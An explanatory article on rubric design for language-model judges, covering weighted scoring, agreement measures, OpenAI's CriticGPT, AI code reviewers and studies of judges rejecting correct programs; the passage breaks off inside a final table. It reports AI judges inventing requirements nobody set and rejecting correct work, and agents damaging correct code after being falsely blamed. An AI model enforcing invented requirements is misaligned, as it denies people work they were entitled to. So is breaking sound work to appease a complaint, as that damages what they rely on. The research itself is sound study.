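# Rubric design for language-model judges: invented requirements, critical failures and nitpicks

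## How a language model grades with a rubric

A language-model judge is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that grades the output of another system, often another language model. Developers use judges when a simple script can't do the grading. A script can compare a number with the right answer, but it can't check whether a long market report covers what the client asked for. Human graders can check this, but they are slow and cost money.

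Most judges work from a rubric, which is the set of written criteria, with any scale and weights, that the developer tells the judge to apply. Each criterion is one requirement, and the judge usually marks it as met or not met. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rubric to educational measurement and sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric yields a single overall judgment, an analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question. The yes-or-no form makes judges easier to study, because a person can answer the same question about the same output and the two answers can be compared directly.

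A language-model judge can make two mistakes that depend heavily on how the rubric is worded and structured. It can fail an answer for breaking a requirement that nobody set. It can also give several small flaws more weight than one serious failure, and so rank a dangerous answer above a sound but untidy one.

### What a judge receives and returns

*LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) prints the full prompt for the judge in its benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks for agents that search the web and write reports. The prompt contains the research question, the agent's whole response and one criterion, which is labelled as objective or subjective, explicit or implied in the question, and must-have or nice-to-have. The judge returns true or false, with a reason of at most thirty words. It does not need to look anything up, because experts have already written the correct figures and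 dates into the criteria. The prompt leaves out the criterion's numerical weight, which is used only when the verdicts are added up.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading program, also sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call, to reduce the risk that the judge's impression of one quality affects its verdict on another. It allows a third verdict, "cannot assess", and requires an explanation for every verdict. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that these explanations are rationalizations after the fact, so a stated reason is only a clue to what produced the verdict. Some judges instead receive the whole rubric at once, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares the two arrangements. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark for research agents, also tests a "partially satisfied" verdict worth half credit.

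Benchmarks are the most visible use of these grades, and training is another. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) lists three uses for a rubric score: ranking candidate responses, selecting good examples to train on, and serving as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score higher. A mistaken criterion does more harm in training than in a benchmark, because the model can learn to satisfy it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) therefore asks the model that writes its rubrics to label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

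Companies also use judges for monitoring. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an effort to turn written principles about objectivity into a measurable signal, and MediaPost reported that OpenAI applied the same grading method to a sample of live user traffic. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes proposals to use judges outside the laboratories to referee scientific papers, mark student work, moderate speech and assess job applications.

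### The weighted score

To turn verdicts into a grade, the usual method multiplies each verdict by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The verdict v is 1 if the judge marks the criterion met and 0 if not, and w is the criterion's importance. If the weights add up to one, no division is needed and the score is the sum of each weight times its verdict. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) notes that existing judges typically give every criterion the same weight, which makes the score the fraction of criteria met. Some rubrics also use negative weights, which subtract points when the output contains a named fault. Sharma and colleagues use weights from −5 to 5 and divide by the sum of the positive weights only.

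Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe that serves four, is ready within 45 minutes and gives quantities in grams. One of the four people has a peanut allergy. The rubric has four criteria whose weights add up to ten. Of the two recipes that come back, one is chicken in a ready-made satay sauce, which contains peanuts. The other is a peanut-free lentil curry, but it serves two and takes an hour.

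| Criterion | Weight | Satay chicken | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains no peanut | 4 | not met | met |
| Serves four | 3 | met | not met |
| Ready within 45 minutes | 2 | met | not met |
| Quantities in grams | 1 | met | met |
| Score | 10 | 6/10 = 0.6 | 5/10 = 0.5 |

The dangerous dish scores higher even though every verdict in the table is correct. The peanuts are a critical failure, a flaw that by itself makes the output unfit for its purpose, but the other criteria outweigh it in the sum. Equal weights would make this worse, with the dangerous dish scoring 0.75 against 0.5. Some rubrics guard against this with a gate, a rule by which failing one criterion fails or caps the whole grade.

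The remaining errors come from the verdicts. Suppose the satay recipe lists "satay sauce" and never uses the word "peanut". A judge that overlooks the peanuts in the sauce marks the first criterion met, and the recipe scores 1.0 instead of 0.6. Marking an unmet requirement as met is a false acceptance.

A third recipe, for bean stew, satisfies the user on all four points and deserves 1.0. It gives every quantity in grams except "a pinch of salt", so a strict judge marks the fourth criterion unmet and the score drops to 0.9. The flaw is real, but it would not stop anyone from cooking the dish. It is a nitpick, a flaw too small to change whether the output is acceptable. How much a nitpick affects the result depends on the scoring rule. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes schemes in which a combined score must reach a threshold and others in which every grader must pass.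 If every criterion here had to pass, the stew would fail because of the pinch of salt, just as the chicken would fail because of the peanuts.

Suppose the judge also marks "ready within 45 minutes" unmet for the stew because the recipe does not list preparation and cooking times separately. The stew takes 40 minutes, so it meets the requirement. The judge has enforced a phantom criterion, a requirement that neither the task nor the rubric states or implies. This causes a false rejection, in which the judge marks a met requirement as unmet. The stew now scores 0.7, and the satay chicken, with its false acceptance, scores 1.0.

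### Phantom criteria and implied requirements

To be useful, a judge must also enforce requirements that the task implies but the user didn't type. People asking for a chicken recipe don't add that the chicken must be cooked through, but a recipe that leaves it raw is a bad answer. The separate preparation time, by contrast, is plainly an invented requirement. Other cases are less clear, such as a warning to check the stock cube's label for traces of peanut. A cook used to allergies might consider the warning obligatory, while another cook might consider it merely helpful.

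Benchmark builders differ on whether unstated expectations count as requirements. Sharma and colleagues include implicit requirements, which are points a well-informed person would expect without asking for them. For example, a good explanation of a medical treatment also mentions side effects or costs. *Rubricon* (2026) includes a much stricter prompt for breaking a task into requirements. It allows only what the task states, excludes "common sense" expectations and tells the model not to invent requirements, so it would leave side effects off the list in Sharma and colleagues' example.

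Labelling a criterion implicit does not establish that the request implies it. In one task from Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the user asks for verified literature on indoor positioning by ultra-wideband radio, with explanations of the methods. One criterion, marked implicit, requires the response to distinguish the principles of three named algorithms. People could disagree about whether a request to explain the methods implies that particular comparison, and specialists would be better placed to argue the point than the user.

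A judge that enforces a requirement written in the rubric is applying the rubric correctly, but the agent under test may have had no way of knowing about the requirement. *DRBench Pro* (2026) creates this gap deliberately. Its agents see a broad research request but not the criteria, and the prompt that generates the request discourages listing the items the criteria cover. That makes sense if the aim is to test whether an agent can work out what a topic requires. Anthropic takes the opposite position for agent tests and recommends that everything the grader checks be clear from the task description. In its example, a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests expect the script at a particular path, so an agent can fail through no fault of its own. Anthropic suggests checking whether two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict. This is a good way to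 catch carelessly written tasks, but two experts can share an expectation that an ordinary user doesn't have.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where a term has several distinct meanings, from vagueness, where a single meaning has unclear boundaries. "Ready within 45 minutes" is ambiguous because the time may or may not include soaking the beans, and a rubric writer can fix that with a definition. "Contains no peanut" is vague about factory traces, and some products will remain borderline however carefully the writer words it. A judge that must answer yes or no then picks a standard. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "normative smuggling" when the model's own standard replaces the user's and the verdict looks like a neutral application of the rule. From the outside, a strict reading of a vague criterion can look identical to a phantom criterion, so any count of phantom criteria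 depends on who decided what the task implied.

### Measuring a judge against people

To find out how often a judge errs, researchers have people answer the same criteria and treat their answers as the reference. For one benchmark, Wang and colleagues had two or three experts label each report independently and then settle their differences by discussion. Several measures compare the two sets of answers:

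- Raw agreement is the share of criteria on which the judge and the people give the same answer.
- The false rejection rate is the share of truly met criteria that the judge marks unmet. The false acceptance rate is the share of truly unmet criteria that it marks met.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: met criteria the judge gets right, and unmet criteria it gets right. Guessing at random gives 50%.
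- Cohen's kappa compares two raters and discounts the agreement that chance would produce: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). One is perfect and zero is no better than chance.
- Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters at once. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement that chance would produce.
- Macro F1 starts from a separate F1 score for each label. That score combines precision (how many of the judge's "unmet" verdicts are right, say) with recall (how many of the truly unmet criteria it finds) in a harmonic mean. Macro F1 is the plain average across the labels.

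Raw agreement with people is a misleading measure of a judge when most criteria are met, as they often are when the systems under test are good. If people mark 90 of 100 criteria as met, a judge that marks everything as met, regardless of the text, agrees with them 90% of the time. A judge that catches 8 of the 10 unmet criteria but wrongly rejects 9 of the 90 met ones agrees only 89% of the time.

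| Judge and test set | Raw agreement | False rejection | False acceptance | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant judge, 90 met and 10 unmet | 90% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0.47 |
| Selective judge, 90 met and 10 unmet | 89% | 10% | 20% | 85% | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Selective judge, 50 met and 50 unmet | 85% | 10% | 20% | 85% | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The constant judge's weakness is obvious from the other summary measures. The selective judge marks 83 criteria met and 17 unmet, so its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.764, and its kappa is (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764), or about 0.53.

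The last row shows a weakness of kappa and macro F1. Both rise because the test set is split more evenly between met and unmet criteria, even though the selective judge's error rates are unchanged. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason, citing the known paradox that kappa can be low when agreement is high. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha. Kappas are hard to compare directly between studies with different shares of met criteria.

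Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for the measure in their title with a short derivation. Suppose a system truly meets a share x of its criteria. The selective judge marks as met 90% of those and 20% of the rest, so it reports 0.9x + 0.2(1 − x). It gives a system that meets 80% a score of 76%, and one that meets 60% a score of 62%. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 14, a factor of 0.7, which is the judge's rate of correct acceptances minus its rate of false ones. Balanced accuracy is that factor plus one, divided by two. For the constant judge the factor is zero, and every system gets a perfect score. Collot and colleagues add that correcting for chance is unnecessary when the truth is known. With rubrics, the truth is usually a set of human labels on which people partly disagreed, so kappa is still useful for measuring how far people agree with one another.

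All these comparisons measure human agreement, which is how closely a judge's grades match those of human raters. Inter-judge agreement is how closely several judges' grades match one another, and it can be high even when human agreement is poor. For example, two copies of the constant judge agree on every criterion. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that when a term has several legitimate readings, agreement among judges may even be more troubling than disagreement, because it makes one reading appear to be the only correct one.

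None of these measures, in its standard form, uses the rubric's weights. The selective judge's balanced accuracy would be 85% whether its two false acceptances both concerned quantities in grams or one of them concerned the peanuts.

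## CriticGPT: counting nitpicks and invented bugs in critiques of code

In June 2024 OpenAI described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that it had trained to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code. The company trained ChatGPT partly on paid contractors' rankings of its answers, and it expected ChatGPT's mistakes to become too subtle for contractors to spot without help. A critic would point out likely mistakes and leave the decision to the contractor.

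CriticGPT receives a question and ChatGPT's answer, then quotes passages from the answer and comments on each, rather than marking criteria as met or not met. It has no rubric, so it must infer from the question what the code is supposed to do, and it may invent requirements. The study's rubric was for the contractors who graded the critiques.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, begin with two critiques of the same faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim. The other contains no errors but raises two minor quibbles and misses the serious bug. A single grade would hide this difference, so they had contractors grade what a critique caught separately from what it should have left out.

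### How contractors graded the critiques

For most of the programs in the training data, a contractor inserted a bug into ChatGPT's code and then described it as if they had found it in a review. In one function, for example, a contractor replaced several separate empty lists with several references to a single list, so that changing one would change them all. To keep the bugs subtle, OpenAI asked contractors to check that a critic model missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

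Contractors then saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without labels showing where each came from. They answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Did the critique point out the known bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Does it contain at least one nitpick?
- Does it contain at least one "fake problem", meaning a bug that does not exist?
- How concise is it?
- How good is it overall, compared with the other three?

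OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), describes nitpicks as "small complaints that are unhelpful". A typical nitpick, from a sample critique in the paper, is that the name of the list-making function is not very descriptive. The form records only whether a critique has at least one nitpick, so a critique with five is marked the same as a critique with one.

Contractors agreed much more often about whether a critique caught the known bug than about whether it contained a nitpick or missed something severe. They also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the code was an ordinary poor answer from ChatGPT with no bug description. Agreement improved considerably on code with an inserted bug and a description of it. McAleese and colleagues credit the description, which gives raters something concrete to look for. That is plausible,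 but the inserted bugs were also more severe on average than ChatGPT's own bugs, and raters may agree more easily about severe bugs. A description of the main bug also doesn't help a rater decide whether a remark about a function's name was worth making, so the nitpick rates rest on judgments that experienced programmers made inconsistently.

### More bugs caught, more spurious complaints

The study tested critics on inserted bugs and on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and a contractor had already caught. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors working unaided. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and then to their unfamiliarity with particular code libraries and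 the difficulty of the bugs.

On natural bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and to ChatGPT's equally often. Yet the models' critiques contained nitpicks and invented bugs much more often than the human ones. Training reduced the rate, and CriticGPT's was clearly lower than ChatGPT's, but McAleese and colleagues still call it "quite high". The contractors were told to favor accurate critiques without nitpicks, so their preference for CriticGPT suggests that they minded a missed bug more than a spurious complaint. But the overall rating also covered style, and the study does not estimate how much each quality affected it.

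Contractors who worked with CriticGPT produced nitpicks and invented bugs at a rate between those of CriticGPT alone and contractors alone. They started from the model's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They often deleted comments but less often added new ones. Other contractors preferred the resulting critiques to critiques people wrote without the model 60% of the time.

Although the form has separate questions about nitpicks and invented bugs, the main results mostly combine them. One chart shows the share of critiques with either fault next to the share with an invented bug. The difference is the share with a nitpick but no invented bug. It leaves out critiques with both faults, so the total share with a nitpick is unknown. The training signal also combined the two faults, because OpenAI trained its reward model, the program that scores critiques during training, to predict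 the overall ranking.

The form has no separate question for phantom criteria. In one of the paper's samples, the user wants a function that opens a file but refuses anything outside a directory called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code only checks that the path starts with those characters, and CriticGPT correctly flags that a directory with a similar name, such as "/safedir_old", would pass. It also criticizes the function for opening files only for reading, which ignores uses that need writing. This is true of the code, but the user never asked to write to files. A contractor could reasonably record this criticism as a nitpick, as a fake problem or as neither. The paper's caption describes the extra comments as real issues whose severity CriticGPT overstated.

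Every program in the two main test sets had a known bug, so the results do not show how often a critic's invented bugs would lead someone to reject a correct program. In a smaller experiment that came closer to testing verdicts, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one correct and one incorrect, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. The critiques did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the remaining bugs were too hard for the critics, because they had sampled many solutions per problem to find correct ones and had used much less computing power on the critiques.

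### Force Sampling Beam Search

Training made CriticGPT cautious. It raised fewer spurious complaints but on natural bugs could miss more severe problems than ChatGPT did. To get longer critiques without training the model again, OpenAI used a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search, which generates many critiques and picks one:

1. The program begins a quotation in the critique, which forces the model to select a passage of the answer and comment on it. It generates four versions.
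2. The reward model scores the four versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program removes the end marker from each of the two, along with any last paragraph that quotes nothing. It then begins another quotation and generates four continuations of each, which makes eight new critiques.
4. It repeats the selection and continuation until it has completed four rounds. The first round gives four critiques and the other three give eight each, for a total of 28.
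5. From all 28, it picks the critique with the highest value of: reward score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

The length modifier sets how much reward score the program trades for an extra comment. Suppose a critique with three comments has a reward score of 1.2 and one with five comments has 0.8. With a modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.5 and 1.3, so the program picks the shorter critique. With a modifier of 0.3, they are 2.1 and 2.3, so it picks the longer one. McAleese and colleagues tried four values, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five comments, and used the four-comment setting as the standard.

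The longer critiques were more comprehensive but also more likely to contain a nitpick or an invented bug. Part of that increase occurs because the measure is whether a critique contains at least one, and each extra comment adds another chance. If each comment independently had a 20% chance of being a nitpick or an invented bug, 36% of two-comment critiques and 67% of five-comment critiques would contain at least one. The curve in the paper therefore can't show whether the model's fifth comment is less reliable than its second.

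The same search made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but their rate of spurious complaints was never low. Contractors working with CriticGPT balanced comprehensiveness against spurious complaints better than CriticGPT did alone at any setting. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know which setting is best for training, because finding out would require collecting a full set of training data at each one, which they considered too expensive.

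### How developers respond to AI review comments

AI reviewers now comment on pull requests, the sets of code changes that programmers submit for approval. Estimates of how often people act on these comments vary widely. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a December 2025 post by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues about the reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, reports that programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) examined review tools that run automatically on the code-hosting site GitHub and found that valid AI comments led to changes between 0.9% and 19.2% of the time, depending on the tool, compared with 60% for valid human comments.

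*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, covering 54,713 comments from three agents in 341 Python projects. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. These rates are not directly comparable with the others, because a developer can mark a discussion as resolved without changing any code.

Developers rarely explain why they leave a comment unresolved. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply. Cynthia and colleagues sorted 470 of these discussions by what the developers wrote:

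| Developer's response | Discussions | Share of 470 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the comment, but left it unresolved | 114 | 24% |
| The code was like that on purpose | 112 | 24% |
| The comment was incorrect | 67 | 14% |
| The comment had little value | 11 | 2% |
| Other responses | 166 | 35% |

The 2% for comments of little value probably understates the number of nitpicks, since a developer who finds a comment trivial has little reason to answer it. The 112 rejections for intentional design are the closest match to phantom criteria. In one, the agent flagged an alert for disappearing late, and the developer replied that this was the desired behavior. In 64 of the 112, the code followed a project constraint that the agent couldn't see, so a requirement that would be sensible in most projects became a phantom criterion. Cynthia and colleagues found only four cases in which the agent had made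 up something about the code.

Developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) give a similar explanation. Of these, 32% reported that AI feedback can be incorrect because the AI lacks unwritten knowledge about the project, and 28% said the same of code or documents outside the pull request. To supply the missing context, 55% used instructions specific to their team or project, and 46% gave the AI reviewer access to more code or documentation.

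Whether a nitpick counts against a reviewer depends on the benchmark. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) uses a language-model judge to sort review comments into bug hits, valid suggestions and noise. Its strict prompt counts a correct and actionable remark about style as a valid suggestion, while noise includes incorrect, irrelevant and speculative comments. A reviewer could therefore make many such nitpicks without adding to its noise count, whereas CriticGPT's graders could have marked them as faults.

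### Filtering comments by severity

An obvious remedy is to have the model rate how serious each problem is and show only the worst. Trębacz and colleagues give a formula for the value of a comment that helps explain the limits of this approach:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes ten more. A comment that is certainly right about a typo and saves two minutes has a value of 2 − 5 = −3 minutes. A comment about a crash that would save 200 minutes if right, but has only a 2% chance of being right, has a value of 4 − 5 − 9.8 = −10.8 minutes. Neither is worth showing. A severity rating measures the time a comment would save if it were right, so it would remove the typo but put the probably imaginary crash at the top of the list.

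*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested such a filter on past faults that had cost the video company Kuaishou money. Using a scale inspired by the CriticGPT study, the system rates every comment from 1 to 7 on whether it is a nitpick, whether the problem is fake and how critical the issue is. It discards comments that score 4 or less on either of the first two questions, then ranks the rest by severity. The table shows results with Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. False alarms are the share of comments that were irrelevant or wrong.

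| Comments shown | Key bugs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, all comments | 37.0% | 94.4% |
| After discarding likely nitpicks and fake problems | 33.3% | 92.0% |
| Ten most severe | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Five most severe | 25.9% | 90.2% |
| Three most severe | 17.8% | 90.0% |
| Three reviewers, only comments raised by more than one | 31.1% | 87.8% |
| The same, after a validator rates them again | 20.0% | 75.4% |

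Keeping only the three most severe comments instead of ten lost almost half of the key bugs and barely changed the share of false alarms. Requiring more than one reviewer to raise a problem did not help much either. The reviewers were three runs of the same model, and about 88% of the comments raised by more than one run were still false alarms, so the runs often made the same mistakes.

The validator, which rereads the code and repeats all three ratings, reduced false alarms the most, but it also discarded about a third of the key bugs that had reached it. The percentages suggest a test set of only about 45 faults, and newer models may rate severity better. Still, the results fit the formula, since a severity rating alone doesn't show whether a crash is real or imaginary.

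OpenAI's Codex reviewer can follow instructions ranging from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Trębacz and colleagues found that, as with CriticGPT, the reviewer made fewer spurious comments under stricter instructions but also found fewer real bugs. In deployment, they chose to miss some bugs because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. They accept more false alarms from the automated checks that help train code-writing models, partly because those checks can use extra information about the task and don't have to guess what the developer wanted. But they warn that a model may still learn to write overly cautious code to satisfy an oversensitive check.

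When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When OpenAI let it read the rest of the project and run the code, it caught more critical issues with fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review improved the results further.

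## Correct programs rejected for requirements nobody wrote

CriticGPT's main tests included no correct programs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) measured how often a judge rejects correct programs. Jin and Chen gave the judge a short task description and a program, which it could not run. The description served as the rubric, and the only criterion was whether the program did what the description specified.

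The tasks, about 700 in all, came from three public benchmarks. HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python exercises, and QuixBugs contains classic algorithms with one small defect each. Jin and Chen paired every task with a correct program and a buggy one, which let them count false rejections and false acceptances on the same tasks. Five models acted as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1. Each judge saw every program under three prompts:

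- The verdict-only prompt asks for a yes or a no.
- The explanation prompt asks for a yes or a no, followed by a short reason why the code does or does not meet the requirement.
- The full prompt asks for a yes or a no. If the answer is no, the judge must then explain what is wrong, pointing to particular lines or behaviors, and write a corrected program.

### The effect of asking for explanations and fixes

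The table gives the percentage of correct programs that each judge rejected. The three numbers in each cell are for the verdict-only, explanation and full prompts, in that order.

| Judge | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 → 58.5 → 73.2 | 35.9 → 74.1 → 87.9 | 35.0 → 45.0 → 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 → 23.2 → 34.1 | 34.7 → 35.1 → 39.6 | 25.0 → 22.5 → 32.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 → 34.1 → 36.0 | 58.5 → 55.7 → 62.3 | 40.0 → 40.0 → 50.0 |
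| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 → 86.6 → 84.1 | 74.7 → 91.9 → 88.2 | 52.5 → 87.5 → 77.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 → 31.1 → 48.8 | 60.9 → 47.8 → 74.3 | 40.0 → 32.5 → 62.5 |

Averaged over judges and benchmarks, the false rejection rate rose from 41.9% to 51.0% and then to 60.7%, while the false acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 8.7% and then to 7.9%.

The change was largest for GPT-4o on MBPP. With the verdict-only prompt, it rejected 184 correct programs and accepted 19 buggy ones. With the full prompt, it rejected 451 correct programs and accepted practically no buggy ones, and its balanced accuracy fell from about 80% to 56%. GPT-4o had already accepted no buggy programs with the explanation prompt, while rejecting about 380 correct ones, so the full prompt added some 70 false rejections without catching any more bugs.

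Jin and Chen conclude that more detailed prompts lead to more misjudgments. Their table supports this for the full prompt, which raised false rejection above the verdict-only rate for every judge on every benchmark, by 3.8 to 52 percentage points. The explanation prompt had mixed effects, lowering false rejection in six of the fifteen combinations of judge and benchmark, including all three for Mistral. On HumanEval, Mistral also accepted more buggy programs with that prompt (14.6% instead of 6.7%), so it had become more lenient rather than more accurate.

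Llama showed a different pattern. The explanation prompt raised its false rejection rate to around 90%, and the full prompt lowered it slightly. On QuixBugs, the full prompt also raised Llama's false acceptance rate from 5% to 30%, although that benchmark has only 40 pairs, so the difference is ten programs.

### What the judges objected to

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections by the main reason in the judge's explanation:

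| Main reason for the rejection | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step, often with no example of a failure | 2,018 | 48.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that the task does not state | 589 | 14.1% |
| The code mishandles a boundary, such as "less than" for "at most" | 553 | 13.2% |
| The code breaks a requirement that the judge has misread | 492 | 11.7% |
| Eight other categories | 538 | 12.8% |

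The 14.1% involve phantom criteria by definition, and some rejections in the smaller categories do too. Jin and Chen use "performance nitpick" for a rejection over slowness when nobody asked for speed, and "readability nitpick" for a rejection over style. Both were rare, but in each the judge turned a preference into a requirement. Even if all eight smaller categories counted, phantom criteria would account for only about 27% of the false rejections. More often, the judge made a false claim about how the code worked.

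In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested twelve models on matched pairs of correct and buggy modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Some judges rejected correct modules because they expected a particular delay, style of reset or coding convention that the specification didn't mention. Others objected to legal features of SystemVerilog, the extended version of the language. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected one module for using such a feature, and neither mentioned the module's actual bug, which was in its reset. Their verdicts still counted as correct, so even a judge's correct verdicts can rest on invented requirements.

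*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) cites earlier work in which a judge was too strict because it required unnecessary error handling.

Farrag also repeated Jin and Chen's experiment and found that the 533 pairs from MBPP cover only 91 different tasks, with each correct program appearing about six times. Judging by the rejection rates, MBPP produced roughly three quarters of the false rejections under the prompts that ask for explanations. The shares in the list of reasons therefore depend heavily on how the judges reacted to a small set of programs.

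Some of the programs labeled correct were wrong. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the benchmark's program returns 6, but 6 factorial is 720, which is not divisible by 7. A judge that rejected this program for faulty logic would have been right, but Jin and Chen's scoring would have recorded a false rejection. After an initial check of the labels, Farrag still found 79 such programs, including some Java translations, that failed on valid inputs. In one round of that search, a judge had already named the real defect in 29 of 39 newly confirmed cases. Claims of faulty logic make up 48.2% of the reasons given for rejection, so some of those claims may have been correct.

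### Whether a request for repairs presupposes a fault

The full prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation and the fix, and a language model writes its answer in order. Unless the judge reasons privately before it answers, the explanation and the fix can't affect the verdict, so writing at length about the code can't by itself explain the extra rejections. However, the judge has already read the request for an explanation and a fix when it gives its verdict.

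GPT-4o's contradictory answers fit this account. Jin and Chen used GPT-4o to check whether each explanation supported the verdict before it. Of the 61 contradictions they found in GPT-4o's own answers, 93% were a no followed by an explanation that the code was fine. Most of Gemini's contradictions were the reverse, a yes followed by a list of defects.

A request for repairs may cause false rejections by implying that something needs repair. The full prompt sets two further tasks if the answer is no and none if it is yes, so a model that has learned to be helpful may treat no as the expected answer. False rejection was higher with the full prompt than with the explanation prompt in twelve of the fifteen combinations, and the three exceptions were all Llama's. But the explanation prompt, as Jin and Chen describe it, asks neutrally why the code does or does not meet the requirement, and it still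 accounts for most of GPT-4o's increase on HumanEval and MBPP. An implied fault does not explain that result well.

Research on agents that edit code also supports the idea. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested 14 recent models on tasks where the work was already correct. After a message falsely blamed that work for a later failure, the models damaged it in up to 60% of runs. However, an outright accusation is stronger pressure than a request for a fix.

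In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) asked two small, older models to fix the same programs repeatedly. In one setup, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had to fix one bug per round, and each round broke 29% of the programs that were correct before it and repaired 6% of the incorrect ones. The researchers also found a pattern of internal activity in Qwen2.5-7B that corresponded to judging code to be buggy. When they suppressed it, the model stopped editing, so it broke no correct programs but also improved no faulty ones. Similarly, a more lenient judge avoids false rejections but lets bugs through.

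Mahmud tested the order of the answer separately from the instruction to reason. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then a short reason. On three models that usually gave short answers, Mahmud tried all four combinations of two changes:

| | Short reason | Step-by-step tracing of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | Standard prompt | Accuracy down by 1 point on average |
| Reason first | Accuracy up by 8 points on average | Accuracy up by 11 to 16 points |

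The improvement came mostly from fewer false rejections. Tracing the circuit after the verdict tripled the length of the answers without making them more accurate. In 15 answers to the standard prompt, the model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite conclusion, but it got all 15 right when it gave the reason first. Reasoning before the verdict can reduce false rejections, and a neutral request for more detail afterwards does not necessarily increase them.

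Jin and Chen's design cannot separate the effects of the full prompt's parts. The full prompt adds a request for a fix to the explanation prompt, but it also asks for a reason only when the judge answers no and requires more specific criticism. No prompt asked for a fix without an explanation, and each prompt had only one wording. Jin and Chen also acknowledge that asking for explanations and fixes may suggest different review criteria, such as best practice. In that case the prompt would have introduced the invented requirements, rather than making the judge apply the same standard more strictly.

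An earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), tested two prompts that drop the request for a fix and put the analysis before the verdict. One tells the judge to list the task's obligations and mark whether each is satisfied, which is close to writing a small rubric first. The other tells it to summarize what the task requires and what the code does, then compare them. GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct HumanEval programs rose from 52.4% to 72.0% with the list and 85.4% with the comparison.

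On MBPP, however, the list lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs from 63.7% to 48.3%. The prompt asks for edge cases and constraints, but many MBPP descriptions are a single sentence, so the judge may have invented some to complete the list. The experiment included no buggy programs, so the gains elsewhere could reflect either better judgment or greater leniency.

### Results with newer judges

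Four of the five judges in the 2026 experiment date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models are far stronger. Farrag's replication, from November 2026, used six models from six companies, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. It kept the original programs and prompts, and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. The rates of false rejection depend on how one treats the faulty labels:

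| Judges and labels | Verdict only | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original judges, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
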